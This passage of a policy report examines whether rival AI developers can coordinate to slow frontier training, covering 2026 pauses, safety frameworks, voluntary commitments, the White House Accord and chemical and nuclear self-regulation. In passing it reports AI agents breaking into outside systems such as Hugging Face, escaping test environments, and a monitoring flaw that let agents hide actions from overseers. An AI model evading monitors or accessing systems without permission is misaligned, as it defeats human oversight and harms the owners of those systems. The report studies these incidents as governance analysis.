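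The September pause also shows how little rivals can observe. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. It did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, 22 days after the restart. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on these announcements, would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

Even a company monitoring its own work can miss things. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

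Rivals can punish a company that breaks an agreement by returning to racing, as in Section 2's repeated game. But this hurts everyone, including the company that imposes the penalty, and a company that thinks racing could end in disaster will struggle to convince others that it would carry out the threat. By contrast, a manager can take away an engineer's access to a computing cluster without putting anyone in danger.

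The last row of the table may matter most to a leading company. OpenAI's new monitoring takes up about 20% of the computing power used by the models it covers, and the company says it will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). OpenAI can spread such a loss over its whole business. Anthropic likewise kept paying people whose projects had to wait and found them other work. When rivals stop together, the leader gives up more than the others and has no way to recover the difference from them.

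A company's authority over its own staff has limits too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not about a pause, but it showed that a board with full formal power can still be forced to back down when most of the staff oppose it and have another employer to go to. A long halt that employees thought pointless might meet the same resistance. The 2026 stops did not test this, because they were short and many of the staff were publicly asking for a slowdown.

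### Where one company's authority ends

A company that pauses its own work also decides when it has done enough to resume. OpenAI set the conditions for ending its September pause, ran the tests and judged that it had passed. METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified the fixes OpenAI made after their review. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be an improvement on relying on an executive's general impression. But if the same company writes and accepts the documentation, it is still under pressure to resume at both steps.

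That pressure is largely commercial. Anthropic's share offering on 19 November raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later the company announced the delay, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's price is weak evidence that investors reward caution, and the delay took no product off the market. OpenAI's two pauses did not interrupt ChatGPT either. All three stops affected future models, so the loss is real but does not show up in the next quarter's sales. No one yet knows how shareholders would react to a halt that let a competitor take existing customers.

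The most important limit is that a company can stop only itself. While OpenAI was holding back in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspend non-essential training after finding that its own models had escaped test environments, according to 北京商报. But by the time Anthropic postponed its big training run in November, OpenAI had been training again for at least a month.

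The companies thus mostly held back at different times. Each stop gave one developer useful time to make its own models and systems safer, but it did much less to slow the frontier, because the fastest company at any moment sets the pace. Stops taken one after another may change who is ahead without giving society more time to prepare. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers, together with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier.

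### Merging the rivals

If rivals lack an enforcement point because they are separate, one answer is for them to combine their efforts. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter. It warned that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

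Theory supports the clause in OpenAI's charter. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams nearly always means less danger, and the clause removes a team when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. But the commitment is weak, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to qualify, and nobody can make it act on that decision. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety, so each company can sincerely regard itself as the project that deserves help. The charter also doesn't require the project that receives help to slow down, and it could instead use OpenAI's researchers and computers to go faster.

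OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to attempting a merger during the 2023 crisis, when OpenAI's board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and combining the two companies. He declined. A merger is probably even less likely now that Anthropic has public shareholders and leads OpenAI in business sales.

A government could do the merging instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would eventually draw the leading companies into one national project. He thought only a government could protect the models from foreign spies and provide a proper chain of command, and that a secure lead would allow the project to spend some months on safety at a critical point. That would happen only if the project's leaders chose to use the lead that way. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which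 advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the stated purpose of racing to AGI.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively argued against a single project. It would end the race among Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China by showing how much was at stake. It could have better security but would also be a more attractive target. They worried most about concentrated power. Competition limits what any one company can demand from customers or governments, whereas the leaders of a single project would control the most capable AI in existence, and few others could resist them.

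In principle, an international project would avoid the race between countries. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, while its member states banned such work everywhere else. An order to stop would then apply worldwide. But governments would first have to agree to the ban and check that the others were complying, and they have the same problems trusting and monitoring one another as companies do.

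The loss of outside checks deserves more weight in this debate after 2026. OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about its failures, but outsiders supplied important parts of the record. METR worked out how many agents had attacked Hugging Face. Transluce, another research group, reported an apparent attempt by OpenAI's agents to break into a US Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed when TechSpot covered it in September. A merged project could also admit outsiders, but a secret national one probably would not, and employees who thought it reckless would have no competing developer to join. Such a project could easily stop work when ordered to, but it would be worse at finding out when it should stop.

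The power to stop frontier training can be separate from the power to conduct it. A government agency, for example, could have the authority to halt any developer without owning any models. This would give the rivals the shared authority they lack while concentrating control much less than a merger would. But the agency would need to know what each company was running, and until the summer of 2026 even OpenAI was not monitoring all of its own training runs that used tools.

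## How rivals come to adopt the same practice without being made to

Rival AI developers have no common authority that can give them orders, yet they already do many things alike. They connect their models to outside software in the same way, publish similar safety documents and warn one another about attacks. None of these shared practices has committed the companies to a common, slower pace. A company gives up much more by slowing down than by adopting the other practices, and most of the pressures that spread a practice weaken as companies have to give up more to adopt it.

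### Practices that pay and practices that cost

Some practices, which can be called self-reinforcing, become more useful to a company as more of its rivals adopt them. Other practices leave each adopter worse off than if it alone had not adopted them, even if all the companies would gain by adopting them together.

Suppose there are five companies, and each one that adopts a practice loses 2 points. If the practice is self-reinforcing, an adopter also gains 1 point for each rival that has adopted it, and a company that stays out gains nothing. Once three companies have adopted it, a fourth benefits from doing the same, because 3 − 2 = 1, and after that no adopter has a reason to stop. Now suppose the practice is not self-reinforcing, and each adopter instead produces 1 point for every company, itself included. A company that adopts it then gains 1 point from its own adoption and loses 2,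 however many others have adopted it. If all five adopted the practice, each would get 3 points, but any one of them could get 4 by dropping out.

In the prisoner's dilemma of Section 2, a company does better by not slowing down, whatever its rivals do. In the stag hunt, a company can benefit from slowing down if its rivals do too, but the first to slow still loses ground while it waits for the others.

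Adoption of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a technical standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, is self-reinforcing. A standard lets 5 models and 100 tools connect through 105 adapters, one for each model and each tool, instead of 500 connectors, one for each pairing. Anthropic released the protocol on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). On 26 March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would support it, starting with its toolkit for building agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google followed within about two weeks, and by 10 April Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025) asked whether MCP had become the de facto standard.

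OpenAI adopted a direct rival's standard after four months. It gave up little, and its products could now use connectors others had built for Claude. A rival might still have worried that Anthropic would later change the standard to suit itself. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and Block had co-founded within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers, the programs that offer a tool or a data source through the protocol. Nobody needs to police the adopters, because a product that departs from the protocol fails to connect, and its maker bears the loss.

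### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Adopting one is a greater burden than adopting a connector, because the company needs staff to test its models for dangerous abilities and the rules may require it to hold a model back. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

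Anthropic had hoped that others would copy it, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A leader's example can prompt rivals to adopt a practice by showing that it is workable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that one company's commitment is evidence against a rival's claim that such a commitment is impractical. Companies that followed also had an existing text to adapt.

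Still, only three frameworks appeared in the first eight months. At a summit in Seoul in late May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies made the promise later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February, xAI's as a draft. By March METR counted twelve frameworks, nine of them published after the Seoul summit.

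The Seoul promise was what game theorists call a focal point, an option that people settle on because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. A public event with a deadline and a definite product can create one. The focal point lasts partly because absentees are easy to spot. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight of the twenty signatories that had not published a framework for severe risks, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Those eight also show that a focal point has little influence on a company that doesn't mind being absent. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, is not among the twenty signatories.

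What stood out at Seoul was whether a company had a framework, and much less what was in it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve as they stood in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| A procedure for changing the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 | Naver |
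| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Every company promised safeguards on released models, which customers and regulators would probably expect anyway. Four left out conditions for halting development, the element that would most directly slow their research. The burden of each commitment doesn't explain the whole table, since thorough testing appears in even fewer frameworks. The frameworks also cover different dangers. METR lists only six of the twelve as covering automated AI research, the main concern behind the calls for pacing, and Meta's is not one of them.

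Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected when a young field is held to the standards of older ones. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have tripled the median just by copying one another more thoroughly.

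Companies use the vaguest wording for their most burdensome commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development. Several companies also measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standard, the next has a reason to do the same.

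Imitation can therefore spread a looser practice as well as a stricter one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. Safety frameworks could loosen in the same way. When Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praised the greater honesty but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. In a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the revision considered such changes improvements and hoped other companies would make them too.

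### Recruits, customers and the "race to the top"

Amodei calls the upward version the "race to the top". *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, applied the phrase to safety frameworks, with companies and countries building on each other's ideas. His November 2026 essay explains more fully that the phrase means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting market-like forces push the rest of the industry towards it. It does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

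Of these forces, Amodei describes hiring in the most detail. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice X, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become "much more interested in X" once a few candidates have said this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. All of this works best for the leading company, but he acknowledges that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

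The hiring story is plausible. A few hundred researchers may matter more to a frontier developer than any regulator does, and a manager can act on a rejection that comes with a reason. But the only source is the head of the company that benefits from the story, and he names no practice that a rival adopted in this way. A rival could also become "more interested" in a practice without adopting it.

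Even if the account is accurate, a practice will spread this way only if candidates can see it from outside, enough of them care about it, and adopting it would hurt the rival less than losing recruits. A published framework can meet all three conditions. A slower pace of research is harder to see, and a company that slows down may lose its market position. Slowing down may also put off recruits who want to work on the most capable models or who will hold shares in the company.

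Customers put even less pressure on developers to slow down. A business that buys from a careful developer gets some of the benefit of that care, such as better protection for its data. But if the developer slows its research, the business gets a less capable model, while the added safety benefits everyone, including the customers of faster rivals.

Events in 2026 fit this pattern. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Altman matched the promise to admit embedded evaluators, which reduces a company's privacy but barely slows it down. No rival responded with a limit on the rate of progress. Earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it did not want to set off a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".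 OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway. This is an imperfect test of whether rivals copy restraint, since few outsiders can have known about the delay at the time. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a better test because it is public, but the company announced it only on 30 November.

### Making private worry public

The AI employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, affected what developers expected of one another but not what each would lose by slowing down. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. The version now on its website lists 1,171. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. OpenAI and Anthropic both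 endorsed the request.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the heads of two companies are both worried, and each would slow down if the other did. If neither says so, each sees only a rival that is racing. The first could learn from a confidential survey that the second is worried, but still wouldn't know whether the second knew the worry was mutual. That matters because the second won't slow down for a rival it expects to race. A public statement addresses both doubts at once, so it can raise the confidence that companies in a stag hunt need before they slow down.

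How far the letter raises that confidence depends on what its signers agreed to. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the drafting because it avoided the word "pause", separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and did not spell out the worst dangers. People who disagreed about all of these could still sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, called the result "softpedaling". He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of their test environments today or later ones that replace humanity. The vague wording attracted signers, but it made it common knowledge only that many insiders think the option to slow down may be needed. A company deciding whether to slow down needs to know that its rivals will too, and no signer promised that.

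The share of employees who signed also varied by company. thezvi reproduces a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. These shares are rough and are weak evidence of what people who never saw the text think, but many signers were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signers among the 1,134 on a copy of the launch-day list. Anonymity protects employees, but it also prevents rivals from knowing who is worried.

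Less than seven weeks later, the heads of four companies endorsed a slower pace. The statement may have made that easier by showing them that their own senior staff would approve, but the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the statement, is at least as good an explanation. Amodei's title and Altman's reply did both use the statement's language of pacing the frontier. That gave the companies a focal phrase, but they still had no obvious number to agree on. Amodei alone has proposed 14 days, 60 to 90 days and "an extra year or two", each for a different purpose.

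### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies could settle such a number through an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, thought it might be the first true AI lobby, although the Forum says it does not lobby. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. xAI had not joined when the Forum published its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

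The Frontier Model Forum identifies good safety practices, supports research and passes information among its members. It has published guides to writing a safety framework and testing for dangerous capabilities, which make it easier for a company to copy the leaders. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

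Sharing of this kind is self-reinforcing, because members that contribute warnings receive the others' warnings, which companies outside the agreement miss. In April 2026 Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which somebody trains a cheap imitation on the answers of an expensive model. US officials estimate that this costs American developers billions of dollars a year, so the members had a strong financial reason to cooperate.

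The Forum is much less able to spread a practice that burdens its members. They fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. A new member must show a record of safety, so the board has grounds for refusing a careless applicant. But to discipline an existing member, the companies' own policy executives would have to act against a colleague's employer. The Forum's operating revenue in its 2025 financial year was $3 million, enough for workshops and reports but not for continuous inspection of companies that spend billions on computing. The sharing agreement doesn't cover the size or start date of a member's next training run, which rivals would need to know to coordinate their pace. The most the Forum could take away from a member that raced ahead is access to the others' warnings, which is worth far less to that member than a lead over its rivals.

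### Fear of a stricter law

Companies may also adopt a burdensome practice because they expect the alternative to be worse. Berkowitz drew on that week's politics in suggesting that public commitments were the industry's way to avoid a harsher crackdown. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz reported that members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session to deal with AI. In the five-company example above, if a law would take 3 points from every company and only joint restraint could prevent it, a company whose refusal would trigger the law would do better to adopt the practice. The threat is weaker if each company expects its own choice to have no effect on whether the law passes.

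The threat also has to stay credible, and two days after Amodei's essay Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. The companies can also weaken the pressure themselves, because it goes away if their promises satisfy legislators. They therefore have more reason to take steps that legislators can see, such as publishing a document, than to change the speed of research.

Sometimes the law later reinforces a practice that companies adopted voluntarily. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the European Union's Code of Practice for AI and California's law SB 53 now both call for them. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine per violation is about a millionth of Anthropic's worth.

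In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a stronger body than the Forum, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

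Their model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The companies had not said what powers the new authority would have. Unless a law makes membership compulsory, a developer that disliked a ruling could resign and keep training models.

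## What became of voluntary promises, 2023 to 2026

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. A developer that joins a standards body but can leave when it dislikes a ruling has made only this kind of promise. AI companies have made many such promises since 2023, mostly to governments. They kept a fair number, but very few of the promises concerned the speed of AI development, and the companies later loosened some of those that did.

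### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments" on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed, as did Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

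No frontier developer agreed to the pause the letter called for, so strictly speaking nobody broke a promise. Seven weeks after the letter, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later advertised as better than GPT-4. Musk had incorporated xAI in the same month as the letter and launched it publicly in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the signers wanted for a while, for its own reasons, but outsiders had no way to check. The letter also included no measure of a model's power, so a developer could have argued that its next model was not powerful enough for the pause to cover.

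### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-made audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. None of the commitments limited how fast the companies developed new models.

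It was hard to tell what would count as breaking these promises. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it didn't apply to a new model slightly behind the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Neither version specified what a company had to do to fulfil a commitment such as "empowering trust and safety teams".

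Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, supplied the missing tests by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded from the original text. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

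The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. No company got full marks, so even if the other five had each met two of the three indicators, the average would be under 21%.)

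A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are also generous. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made audio and images, but half of them got the points despite making no models that produce either.

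The individual indicators reveal more than the totals. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, and the companies that signed in July 2023 scored much higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, much of what looks like compliance would have happened without any promise, though the study cannot measure how much. The study mainly criticizes the design of the commitments. The White House asked for public promises but set up nothing to monitor them, when it could have asked each company to report after six months on what it had done.

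### Seoul, and a promise to stop

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Each company was to set thresholds in its safety framework beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below them, it agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Taken literally, this was a promise by most leading developers to stop under certain conditions.

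By METR's count, eight of the eventual signatories openly broke the Seoul commitments by publishing no framework. Breaking the promise to stop is much harder to detect, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. METR also found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four had promised governments such conditions when they signed in Seoul.

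In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians publicly accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information about it only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text required openness but set no deadline for publishing safety information and appointed nobody to rule on disputes, so both sides kept their positions.

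### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their rules

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk, with safeguards in place, was rated "high" or lower on a scale that went up to "critical". In April 2025 the company issued a new version and said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the situation had really changed and announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

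OpenAI argued that a rival's careless release would already have raised the danger to the world, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. This is a reasonable argument about misuse. If anyone can get help with a weapon from one company's model, another company protects few people by refusing. But the clause also applied to models that might escape their developer's control, and there the argument is much weaker, because a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger whatever the first one does.

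Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had similarly warned that its adoption of the measures in its own framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted comparable ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause training. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. The third version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the stricter measures are now recommendations. Anthropic still says it would delay development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

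Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also doubted that any developer could reach the highest levels of security without government help. These reasons fit the game theory in Section 2, but they were just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 its models were closer to the point at which the company might have had to keep that promise.

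Both companies changed their rules publicly, before the old ones applied, and gave reasons. That is more honest than a quiet breach, but the result is much the same for a rival deciding whether to rely on the promise, because a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes has only told others what it currently intends.

The companies' later behaviour also differed from their promises in an unexpected way. Anthropic postponed a training run nine months after giving up its broad promise to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's August 2026 pause over Astra only partly followed that rule, because smaller runs continued, but it is the closest any frontier developer has come to publicly keeping a promise to stop. The pause came less than a month after the company disclosed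 the Hugging Face break-in, when ignoring its own rule would have been unusually awkward.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

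Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea came from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed it, as Stan (2026) notes in *‘This is a start’*.

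Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control and audit that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how well they behave, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
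4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The first layer's controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This requirement is a direct response to the summer's incidents. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta had reported an incident of its own.

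The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties and no slowdown. On the day he signed it, Trump said that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The companies also gave up little by signing, since several of the practices were already in place (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, and they acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

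Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself. A news report on the afternoon of the signing supported his doubts about self-policing. Basu notes that, according to the New York Times, OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Executives could also brush aside warnings from an internal team of the kind the Accord describes. The team would then depend on the board committee, but in 2023 OpenAI's directors could do little against determined staff and a popular chief executive.

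The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording about the board is softer, since the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

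The Accord is still better designed than the 2023 commitments because it brings in an outside assessor and now has deadlines that a journalist could easily check. But the standards due in January are internal. If each company writes its own, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its standards even if they are too low. The auditor's reports also go to the company's own directors, who would have to decide whether a bad one justified delaying a product.

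### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two other American industries turned to self-regulation after disasters, and researchers have since studied the results. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, and they assessed their own progress. In the early years, no outsider verified that progress, and the association punished nobody for falling short.

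Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases from thousands of chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each release by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies when they joined, and then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

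Companies chose whether to belong, so the study cannot prove that membership caused the slower progress. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found, in 2013, that members had substantially fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme. Companies seem to have kept the part of the promise that served them, which would explain both findings. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas people downwind bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

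The nuclear industry's programme put much more pressure on its members. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the American utilities that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. It sends teams of experts, including engineers on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, but not to the public. Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 history of the institute, called the utilities "hostages of each other", because another serious accident anywhere could have finished the whole industry.

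Insurance costs and federal regulation added to the peer pressure. The utilities' joint insurer requires INPO membership and considers the institute's evaluations when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the company's senior management was to blame, and the top two executives soon left. INPO had no power to close the plant itself, but the commission's shutdown gave the directors a strong reason to listen.

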